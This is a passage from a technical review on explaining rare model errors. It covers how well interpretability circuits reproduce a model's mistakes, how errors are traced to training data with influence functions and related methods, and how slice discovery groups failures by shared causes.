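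The other tests come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing circuit methods. Three models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test, and the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, also did subtraction. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the harder ARC questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit. Even with that many errors in the data, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

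Subtraction is the closest of these tasks to a test of rare errors, with an error rate of about 5%. Its average faithfulness was almost perfect, differing from 1 by 0.0036 when averaged over circuit sizes. But the test set contains only 56 errors, so an error agreement of 50% would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the model made only seven errors on it. The better a model is at a task, the more prompts it takes to measure error agreement. Work that Zhang and colleagues cite links arithmetic mistakes to simple heuristics that give the right answer too little support.

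### Whether rarity, narrow margins or a simple bias explains the gap

Only about 1% of the IOI prompts used to find the circuits were errors, so they carried little weight in the search. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the 100,000 test prompts, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Using 500 different errors and 500 correct examples worked slightly better, with rates of 44.2% and 91.4%. More exposure to errors raises error agreement but leaves it well below correct agreement, and the result for Gemma-2 on ARC suggests the same.

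Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model chooses the wrong answer by only a small margin. If the wrong answer's logit is 0.2 higher than the correct answer's and ablation changes the difference by 0.5, the circuit will often give a different answer, even if it contains the right mechanism. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by a margin within 0.1 of the error's.

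On some ARC tasks, this accounted for much of the gap. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1's connections had a correct agreement of 80.0% over all the harder questions but only 46.7% on the matched ones. Its error agreement was 54.9%, so it reproduced errors slightly better than equally narrow successes. But for Gemma-2 on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes.

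On IOI, narrow margins explain very little of the published circuit's failure to reproduce errors. Of the 884 errors, 805 could be matched to correct answers with similar margins, and on those pairs the circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Narrow margins explain more of the failure for the EAP-IG circuit under resample ablation, where matching cut the gap between the two rates from 46 points to 22.

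Matching by margin does not rule out the possibility that ablation shifts every logit difference toward the right name. Such a shift would preserve narrow successes and erase narrow errors, so the matched comparison would still show a gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the circuits' outputs directly. On IOI, setting the overall error rate equal to the model's did not consistently recover the model's particular errors. On the harder ARC questions, a constant adjustment for each answer letter worked much better for one circuit of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, raising error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Much of what that circuit lacked may have been a general preference for certain letters, regardless of the question's content.

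### Restoring the missing attention heads

For IOI, Zhang and colleagues then searched for the omitted heads that the errors depend on. They started from the published circuit, left all the MLPs active, and considered adding any of the model's 144 heads at any of 25 positions, such as the final token. Excluding the 26 head-position combinations already in the circuit left 3,574 possible additions.

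Testing all of these at every step would have taken too long. They put an adjustable gate on each omitted head, which moved its activity between the average and its actual value on the prompt. The gradient for a gate estimates whether opening it would bring the circuit's answers closer to the model's, including the wrong ones. They then tested the most promising additions singly, in pairs and in groups of up to 16, on 42,584 prompts of which the model had got 463 wrong. At each step they kept the option with the highest

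score = error agreement − 8 × (fall in correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − a small penalty per added head.

They also removed unnecessary additions, which left 63 added combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the published circuit reproduced 32 of the errors (14.2%) and the extended circuit reproduced 169 (75.1%). Agreement on the prompts the model answered correctly fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, so the extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers.

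A typical random extension would produce about a quarter of that gain. Random extensions of matching structure had error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. A constant shift toward the repeated name does not explain the rest. When Zhang and colleagues applied a shift to the published circuit that was large enough to lower its correct agreement to the same 98.93%, error agreement reached only 20.4%. The extension also helped under resample ablation, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

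The number of correct answers lost is less certain. In a further check on 5,200 fresh prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was supposed to allow. A drop of that size on the 26,000 prompts would have lost about 219 correct answers, more than the 137 errors gained. The repaired circuit is also more than three times as large as the original, which makes it harder to understand.

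The repair is valuable because Zhang and colleagues traced how the added heads produce the wrong name. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed at each earlier position. In most of the recovered errors, information about the object changes what the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers. This alters the Name Movers' queries and shifts their attention toward the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues copied only this altered signal into the published circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

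Replacing "bone" or another object with "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 errors, which supports the same route. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the replacement while holding the S-Inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The other 39 do not need that route. Trying several replacement objects would help show whether the effect depends on something about bones or something about snacks.

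Altered keys also cause errors. Five omitted heads in the first layer affect how the model represents the right name, and so the key that later heads compare with their queries. With the altered key, the right name gets less attention from the Name Movers and more from the heads that suppress whatever name they attend to. On one prompt, this makes the model answer Vanessa instead of Katie. Copying the altered keys for the right name into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys from other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either change alone can produce at least 18 of the errors. An investigator who found one change could easily have stopped before finding the other.

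For most of the recovered errors, the published circuit already contained the heads that write the wrong name but lacked the inputs that lead them to do so. This explanation covers one circuit on one task, and even the extended circuit does not recover 56 of the 225 test errors.

### Searching for the worst cases

Error agreement covers only prompts the model gets wrong. The 2024 worst-case search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also covers prompts it gets right. Over their million IOI combinations, the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64.

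In all ten of the worst IOI cases, the model predicted the right name, but in eight of those cases the circuit's top prediction was "them". These errors are the reverse of the ones Zhang and colleagues studied, and a circuit could do well on one test and badly on the other.

The evidence about romantic objects is suggestive but mixed. Six of the ten cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball. Four of the ten use the same prompt about Erica and Justin, with different replacement activity. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sorted all the results by object, kisses and necklaces stood out. They then repeated the test with replacement prompts that shared the original's object and place, as in the circuit's first evaluation. The average divergence fell to 0.59, but in each of the ten worst cases the circuit now chose the repeated name while the model chose the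 right one. Eight of these cases involved a ring, a kiss or a necklace, but all ten began with two people who "had a lot of fun", so the template may matter as much as the object.

On the docstring task, the ablation itself introduced the wrong answer in seven of the ten worst cases. In all seven, the replacement activity came from the same function, which has an argument called `file`. The circuit answered `file` each time, even though that argument did not appear in the actual prompt.

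The circuit that chooses a later year was more robust, and its worst cases were predictable. They combined a starting year such as 1694, which allows only a few endings, with replacement activity from a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them. But Zhang and colleagues left this task out because the model always gets it right, so the circuit's robustness is not evidence about errors.

A search like this needs enough samples to cover the tail. To get an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence, one can take n independent samples, put them in order and use a value slightly above the 99% mark, such as the one at 99.5%. This fails only if too few samples come from the top 1%. In general, for the percentile p and a safety margin ε,

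chance that the bound holds = chance that fewer than (p + ε) × n of the samples fall below the true percentile.

The number of samples falling below follows a binomial distribution, so the chance can be calculated exactly. For the 99th percentile with an ε of 0.5 points, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile with an ε of 0.05 points, 31,236 samples give 99.9% confidence.

GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so all of its errors could lie above the 99th percentile, and a bound at that percentile would prove nothing about them. The million combinations are also far from independent, because they come from only 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously treat them as 1,000 samples and estimate about 93% confidence in their 99th percentile bound.

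For very small networks, a proof can replace sampling. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, joined an image classifier to a copy of its circuit and used verification software to prove that their outputs stay close for every image within a small distance of a given one. Circuits chosen by sampling met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen by proof always met it and were only slightly larger, but they took 3 to 50 minutes each to find, instead of a fraction of a second. If the model gets the starting image wrong by a wide enough margin, this guarantee means the circuit must get it wrong too. The software can't yet handle large language models.

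### How much a circuit depends on the wording and the method

It may not be a coincidence that the ten worst IOI cases share a template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the same task and found that prompts with the same template had similar circuits, while different templates often relied on different ones. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the templates formed two groups, and the circuits in one group shared almost no connections with those in the other. Wu and colleagues doubt that any circuit can cover a task that people can phrase in countless ways. If a model errs mainly on an unusual phrasing, a circuit averaged over common phrasings may leave out most of the circuit the model uses for the unusual one.

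The choice of components also matters. Li and Subramani compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost when they ablated other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more under EAP-IG and 5.4 points more under another method. For circuits made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

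Neurons do specific work, but few recur from one example to the next, so anyone studying a rare error has to identify them again for nearly every prompt. Attention heads and MLP blocks are more stable across examples but mostly do general work. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were MLP blocks, and most of those blocks probably contribute to both right and wrong answers.

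The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. These circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So when a circuit fails to reproduce an error, running a second method on the same prompts is an easy way to check whether the omission comes from the method.

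### Evidence that errors use the usual mechanism

When a circuit fails to reproduce an error, the model may still have used part of the same mechanism. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability at Scale* on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should answer yes only if the amount is in the range. Alpaca is right 85% of the time.

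Their hypothesis was that the model makes two comparisons, one with the lower limit and one with the upper limit, and answers yes if the amount passes both. They trained a search method to find the directions in Alpaca's internal state that hold the two results. Then they swapped a result from one prompt into another. If the range is $2 to $8 and the amount is $9, the answer should be no. With "below the upper limit" copied from a prompt where it was true, the answer should become yes. The measure is

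interchange accuracy = share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

The best interchange accuracy at any layer and position was 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca gets right and 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that it gets wrong. Random directions score about 0.5, so if that also holds for the errors, the swaps kept more than half of their advantage over chance. They also tended to work at the same places in the network, as the results for errors and for all prompts had a correlation of 0.84. Wu, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the model processes the prompts it gets wrong in the same way and may narrowly miss the right output.

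This is real evidence for a shared mechanism, but a near miss is only one reading of it. If Alpaca had made one of the comparisons incorrectly, copying in a correct result could repair the answer just as well. The errors were also fairly common, and the researchers had already excluded very narrow and very wide price ranges because the model made too many mistakes on them. They themselves call for more detailed modeling of errors. (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) later used variables of this kind to predict whether an answer is correct.)

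In both the Alpaca and IOI studies, parts of the mechanism behind correct answers remain active during errors. On IOI, Zhang and colleagues also identified inputs from outside the circuit that make those parts give the wrong answer.

Results on factual questions are similar for the final stage. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 questions, many of which shared answers, such as people's countries of citizenship. For each answer, Rana averaged a model's internal states over the questions where it gave that answer, right or wrong. From about the middle of the network onward, the model's state on a question was usually closest to the average for the answer it was about to give, so wrong answers formed in the same way as right ones.

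When the model answered a question wrongly, shifting its state near the end of the network from the average for the given answer to the average for the right answer corrected 83% to 97% of errors. Random shifts of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. The shifts almost never worked before the answer could be read from the state. But the late shifts were close to half the length of the state itself, and Rana acknowledges that they could write the new answer in directly. Shifts toward a randomly chosen third answer produced that answer nearly as often. The experiment therefore supports the idea that correct and wrong answers share a final stage, but it does not explain why the model arrived at the wrong country. These models were also wrong on a third to a half of the questions, so many errors may reflect missing knowledge.

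A model can also make an error when the mechanism behind its correct answers is present but other parts of the model outweigh it. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined the attention heads and neurons that contribute directly to a model's output when it balances parentheses. Some reliably favored the correct token over its competitors, while others did so only in certain contexts. The paper attributes the errors to unreliable parts outweighing reliable ones. If a search for the task's circuit kept only the reliable parts, the resulting circuit would balance parentheses better than the model does but omit the cause of the errors.

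## Tracing an error to the training data

Even a complete circuit for an error does not explain why training produced it. Training data attribution looks for individual training examples whose removal or alteration would have led to a model that gets the prompt right. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model, run the prompt again, and repeat for every other example. With a million examples, that takes a million training runs, so researchers estimate the result instead.

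### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted an estimate from statistics. Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on training example z. The goal of training on n examples is to find the θ that minimizes the average loss, R(θ). At the minimum, the slope of R, written ∇R, is zero.

Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training then minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the minimum moves from θ to θ + s. The slope must be zero there too:

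∇R(θ + s) + ε ∇L(z, θ + s) = 0.

For a small shift, ∇R(θ + s) is roughly H × s. H is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. Solving for s gives

s ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the shift by the slope of whatever output f one wants to explain gives the influence function:

change in f after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

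Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as f. For a language model's error, f can instead be Δ, the wrong token's logit minus the contrast token's. If Δ is 0.4 and the formula gives a change of −0.5 for removing some document, then removing it should lower Δ to −0.1, putting the contrast token ahead of the wrong one.

The term ∇L(z, θ) measures how steeply the example's loss still changes with the weights at the end of training. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers tend to have more influence. H⁻¹ is larger where the other examples constrain the weights less, and ∇f measures how much a change in each weight affects this particular output. In a model with one weight, slopes of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 5 give an influence of 2 × 3 / 5 = 1.2, divided by n. If few other examples constrain the weight and the curvature is only 0.5, the influence is ten times larger.

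The Hessian is the hardest part to compute. GPT-2 small has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian has about 16 quadrillion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇f iteratively. They need to do this only once per error, and then they compare the result with each training example's gradient. Deep networks add another difficulty, because training usually stops short of a true minimum and the curvature in some directions is zero or negative. Adding a constant to the curvature makes the inverse usable, but the formula then no longer estimates exactly what retraining would do.

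Koh and Liang tested the method on errors they had deliberately caused. They trained a simple model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 patients and 127 variables. The training data originally included 24 children under 10, of whom 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 other variables had larger ones than the variable for being a child. But for a randomly chosen child that the model misclassified, the 4 children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

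### Why an isolated error may depend on a few examples

Those four children illustrate, on a small scale, what Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019 as a general feature of learning. In his account, data consists of many distinct kinds of case, a large share of them rare, and a model cannot do well on a kind that is missing from its training data. If a kind makes up a fraction f of the data, the chance that n training examples include none of it is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn).

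Suppose users ask 10,000 unusual kinds of question, and each kind has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing as any given training example or later question. Together they account for 1% of questions. A training set of a million examples will have no examples of about 37% of these kinds. If the model fails on those and nothing else, its error rate is about 0.37%, and the errors will seem unrelated.

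A single mislabeled example can also cause a rare error. When the training data contains only one example of a kind of case, nothing in the data distinguishes an unusual but correct label from a wrong one. A model that memorizes rare examples because they are useful will therefore also memorize some wrong labels, with no other examples to outweigh them.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such dependence in image classifiers. Their measure was

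influence of i on j = chance of getting test image j right with training image i − chance without it.

For "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why", Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the data. Every training image was therefore present for some models and absent for others, so they could use the same 2,000 models to estimate the effect of any training image on any test image. They kept the pairs in which the models had memorized the training image and its presence raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. This left 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

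"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" identifies pairs in which a training image made the model substantially more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, removing all the training images in these pairs and retraining 100 times lowered average accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, 2.4 of which came from those images. So a gap in the training data can cause isolated errors while barely affecting other predictions. Some of the dependence comes from how people collected the photographs, since the strongest pairs were almost always near duplicates or pictures taken together, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker.

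The experiment shows what happens when good examples are missing, but it does not test how often a single bad example causes an error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes a similar pattern in language models, in which false continuations can become more probable than true ones when the correct facts are rare or inconsistently worded.

### What accuracy costs

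Datamodels extend the idea of training on random subsets. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. For each test image they then fitted

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images included,

where the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one. At the rate they report, training that many models takes about a week on a machine with eight processors. That is feasible only because each model trains in 17 seconds.

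The fitted weights showed that many correct answers were fragile. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make the average retrained model misclassify them. Mislabeling training images had a stronger effect, and 35 mislabeled images were enough to do the same for half of the test set. This supports the idea that bad examples can do more harm than missing ones.

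*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of the training with approximation. It treats the network as linear near its final weights, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, and applies a formula that works well for simple classifiers. It then averages the results over several models and sets small scores to zero. On one image task and one text task, it predicted the effects of changing the data about as well as datamodels, with between 1/100 and 1/1,000 of the computation.

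EK-FAC keeps the influence function but approximates the Hessian. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. The method requires only one trained model and extra passes through the training data, so researchers have been able to use it on models with billions of weights.

These methods mostly predict what an average retrained model would do, but the error was made by one particular model. Training the same network on the same data with a different random seed may remove the error, and as Park and colleagues note, the data cannot explain differences between models trained with different seeds. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, then works backward through every training step to calculate exactly how the output depends on the weight given to each example.

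| Method | Training required | Cost of explaining one more error |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Hundreds of thousands of models | Small |
| TRAK | Several models | Small |
| EK-FAC | None beyond the original model | Small |
| MAGIC | A training run that can be repeated exactly | As much as training 3 to 5 models |

For a single important error in a small or fine-tuned model, MAGIC can be the option that needs the least compute. It requires a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and standard training often doesn't meet this condition.

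### Checking an attribution by retraining

The standard check removes random groups of examples, retrains the model, and compares its actual outputs with those the scores predict. Park and colleagues call the rank correlation between actual and predicted outputs the linear datamodeling score. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods, including TRAK and EK-FAC, scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data.

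A high score of this kind is weaker evidence about a rare error than it seems. If an error depends on one document, a random 1% deletion leaves that document in place 99 times in 100, so the correlation mostly reflects how well the method ranks the other documents. A more relevant test is to delete the examples the method identified. Ilyas, Park and colleagues did this with datamodels, deleting between 10 and 1,280 training images, and found a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual effects. That figure pools many test images and deletion sizes, so it is not comparable with MAGIC's.

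Influence functions give less accurate estimates as networks grow. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 on a misclassified image, using a network with about 2,600 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the check on larger networks. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network but 0.22 in the 50-layer ResNet-50. For an image with a median loss, it fell from 0.82 to 0.19. Estimates were usually better for the high-loss image, which is mildly encouraging for work on errors, but each of these figures comes from a single image.

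On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was itself unreliable. Training for two more passes on all the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph in 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that such validation procedures may be responsible for the apparent fragility. Whether the influence estimates or the validation is at fault, an investigator should retrain several times without the named examples, several times without an equal number of random ones, and several times on all the data. If the error disappears in half of the runs on all the data, its disappearance after a deletion is weak evidence that the deleted examples caused it.

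### Tests on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the data that should teach a particular fact or point of grammar, then checked whether influence methods could find that data. For facts, they started with a model trained on Wikipedia. From its training data, they removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact the model had learned, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one.

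The model trained on the remaining text failed to recall 261 of the roughly 660 facts the original model could recall, but it still recalled about 400. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can often infer a fact from related facts. Either way, the missing sentences explain fewer failures than a simple version of the long-tail account would suggest.

Some errors disappeared after the deletion. The net loss was only 3.2% of the 3,221 facts tested, which implies that about 160 facts became correct. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about Warsaw, for example, let the model correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The sentences about Warsaw were true, so checking the training data for false statements would not have found this cause. However, the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and with only one run of each,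 chance may account for part of both the gains and the losses.

The influence methods performed poorly on facts that the model lost. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, two thirds mentioned only one part, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better on grammar, reaching 86% on one construction but only 30% on another.

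Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided the problem of related facts by inventing new ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value, and varied how many documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. These results are encouraging for rare errors that depend on a single document, but adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. On a second task, with rules for sorting objects, no gradient method recovered more than 32% of the relevant documents.

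They traced much of the failure to the loss function. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds are log[p / (1 − p)]. If the model has learned a sentence so well that p is 0.99, the key token counts for only a hundredth as much. A false sentence that a model has memorized could therefore rank low for the very error it caused. Using the log-odds and averaging only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. With TRAK, switching to the log-odds increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%. With both changes, EK-FAC's rose from 30% to 46%.

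Both studies mainly trace answers that a model got right, while others start from bad outputs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces harmful text, stereotypes and factual errors to training data. It uses gradients of the model's internal representations because gradients over all the weights are so large. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, predict a model's behavior from sparse autoencoder features and estimate how each fine-tuning example changes that prediction. Retraining without the examples they flagged raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, but this gain in average accuracy does not establish which example caused which mistake. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) extends attribution to open-ended answers by adjusting the model toward and away from an output and comparing the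 training examples' losses under the two versions. Its scores agreed strongly with the results of retraining from scratch.

### Many weak influences and missing examples

An error may come from many training examples that each contribute a little. Suppose that Δ is 0.4 and that 5,000 documents each raise it by 0.0002. Removing the 100 most influential documents lowers Δ by only 0.02, and bringing it to zero would require removing 2,000. Which documents rank highest is then largely due to chance, even though the training data as a whole caused the error. Similarly, if 50 web pages repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though together they cause the error.

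Scoring whole groups of documents helps, but the influence function assumes a small change to the weights. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can change the weights a lot, and adds a correction that improved the estimates in linear models.

Missing data is harder to detect, because a method that ranks training examples can't rank one that isn't there. It still ranks some example first. In the hospital data, it put the four remaining children at the top, and a person had to work out that the fault was the absence of the other 20. The influence function can estimate the effect of adding an example, by setting ε to +1/n, but someone must first think of the example. To test for a gap, one can write new examples of the suspected kind, retrain with them added, and compare the result with that of adding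 the same number of unrelated examples. The test prompts should be new ones of the same kind as the failed prompt, since a model trained on the failed prompt may memorize the answer.

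## Grouping errors to find shared causes

Retraining a model to check the cause of one error takes a lot of compute. If several errors have the same cause, finding what they have in common may reveal it faster. Researchers call this search slice discovery. A slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property, such as X-rays taken from the side, and that the model gets wrong unusually often.

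### How slice discovery works

Most methods start by turning each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists. They then find groups of inputs on which the model often errs and describe each group in words. The final step is to test the description on new inputs that fit it, since the group may have a high error rate by chance or the description may be wrong.

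Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, give this criterion for an attribute that matters:

error rate with the attribute ≫ error rate without it.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs that all have the same correct label, and 20 of the errors are among the 200 inputs that mention a date. The error rate is 10% with a date and 0.8% without one, so dates are worth investigating. Suppose also that the word "not" appears in 60 of the 100 inputs the model gets wrong and in 60% of those it gets right. The error rate is then 1% with or without it, although someone who read only the errors would probably notice the word before the dates.

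Many later methods build on or compare themselves with Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. They were concerned with cases like a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, and so misses the condition in patients without a drain. Domino places images and phrases in the same embedding space, so the phrases closest to a group of images can describe it. To form the groups, it fits a statistical model in which the probability of each image is a sum over groups of

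size of the group × fit of the embedding × (frequency of the correct label in the group × frequency of the model's answer in the group)^γ.

A high γ favors groups whose members share the same kind of mistake, and a low γ favors groups of images that look alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice. They created the weaknesses by making a subclass rare in the training data, tying the label to an irrelevant attribute, or corrupting some labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. So even when a describable slice existed, the best method of the time usually missed it.

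### Newer ways to form and describe groups

Liu and colleagues extended Domino to use the written reports and metadata that accompany chest X-rays. They name a group by finding words that are more typical of its misclassified images than of correctly classified images of the same class:

distinctiveness of a word = average weight in the error group − average weight in the correct group.

Each word's weight measures how characteristic it is of a particular text. To test the method, researchers trained classifiers with deliberate faults. One classifier for enlarged hearts had seen very few side views of the condition. Of the ten images most typical of the best group, an average of 62% belonged to this weak slice when the method used only images, and 91% when it used only metadata, which records the view. Among all misclassified images, the share was 30%.

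The method did worse when the fault was corrupted labels. Only three of its seven versions beat the simple baseline, and the metadata version fell to 36%. The most distinctive word in that experiment was "portable", but the corrupted labels were on frontal views. Portable machines usually take frontal views, but anyone who took the word literally would have investigated the wrong thing. The weak slice made up 20% of every test set, and results improved when Liu and colleagues raised it to 30%. Slices that contain rare errors would usually be much smaller.

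A description can also be wrong because it comes from a separate model that has no access to how the failing model reached its answer. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's explanation was "man" and another method's was "native". Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. For each concept in a misclassified image, they calculate

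importance = (1 − c) × KL(label prediction with the concept off, original prediction) + c × KL(label prediction with it on, original prediction),

where c is the model's probability that the concept is present. They group the errors by the most important concepts, then describe each group by the concepts that would most change its membership if altered.

On a standard test in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, 83% of the top ten images in CB-SLICE's matched groups belonged to the known weak slices, compared with 62% for Domino on the same classifier. CB-SLICE's descriptions were also more specific. The classifier gets about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the usual explanation, that it relies on the background, does not fully explain its errors. In one group of errors, the classifier had also wrongly predicted that the bird was medium-sized. About 94% of the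 medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so the background and the predicted size together pointed to the wrong label.

Sometimes the classifier predicted all the important concepts correctly and still got the label wrong, typically because that combination of concepts was rare in training. Separating these errors from those caused by a wrongly predicted concept is useful for choosing a remedy. But the method needs a model with a concept bottleneck and a good list of concepts, which few language models have.

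*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the descriptions before forming the groups. A language model suggests conditions that might make an object hard to detect, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and the system derives others from captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. If a condition contributes to errors, the error rate should rise with the score, so the method keeps only conditions for which it finds a steep enough rise. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

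On a benchmark with expert-defined slices, GH-ESD had a top-ten precision of 73%, compared with 63% for *HiBug2* (2025), which tags images and searches for tag combinations with high error rates. Full sentences can capture relationships, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, that the tags "bicycle" and "hidden" leave out. However, the researchers prepared the benchmark by replacing every wrong prediction outside the expert slices with the right answer. This makes scoring cleaner, but it removes the isolated errors that would be mixed in with the slices in practice.

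In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for failures in image generators by generating new prompts instead of relying on the errors in a fixed test set. Each prompt names one of 758 objects or other entities, first alone and then with one or two of 437 attributes. A vision-language model checks 25 images per prompt. A prompt counts as a slice if the success rate is below 80%, and the search then skips all longer versions of it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 they found 247,430 slices, including dusty chopsticks and sitting zebras. The entities and attributes that the model drew badly tended to be rarer in its training data, but it also failed on some fairly common ones, such as badminton.

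The checking model agreed with people on only about 85% of attributes, so some slices near the 80% cutoff may reflect the checking model's mistakes. The search is also designed to find frequent failures. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, there is a 78% chance that 25 images will include no failures. The approach is more promising for errors that are rare because few inputs trigger them, since a researcher can write as many prompts of a suspected kind as needed.

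### Sorting the errors of language models

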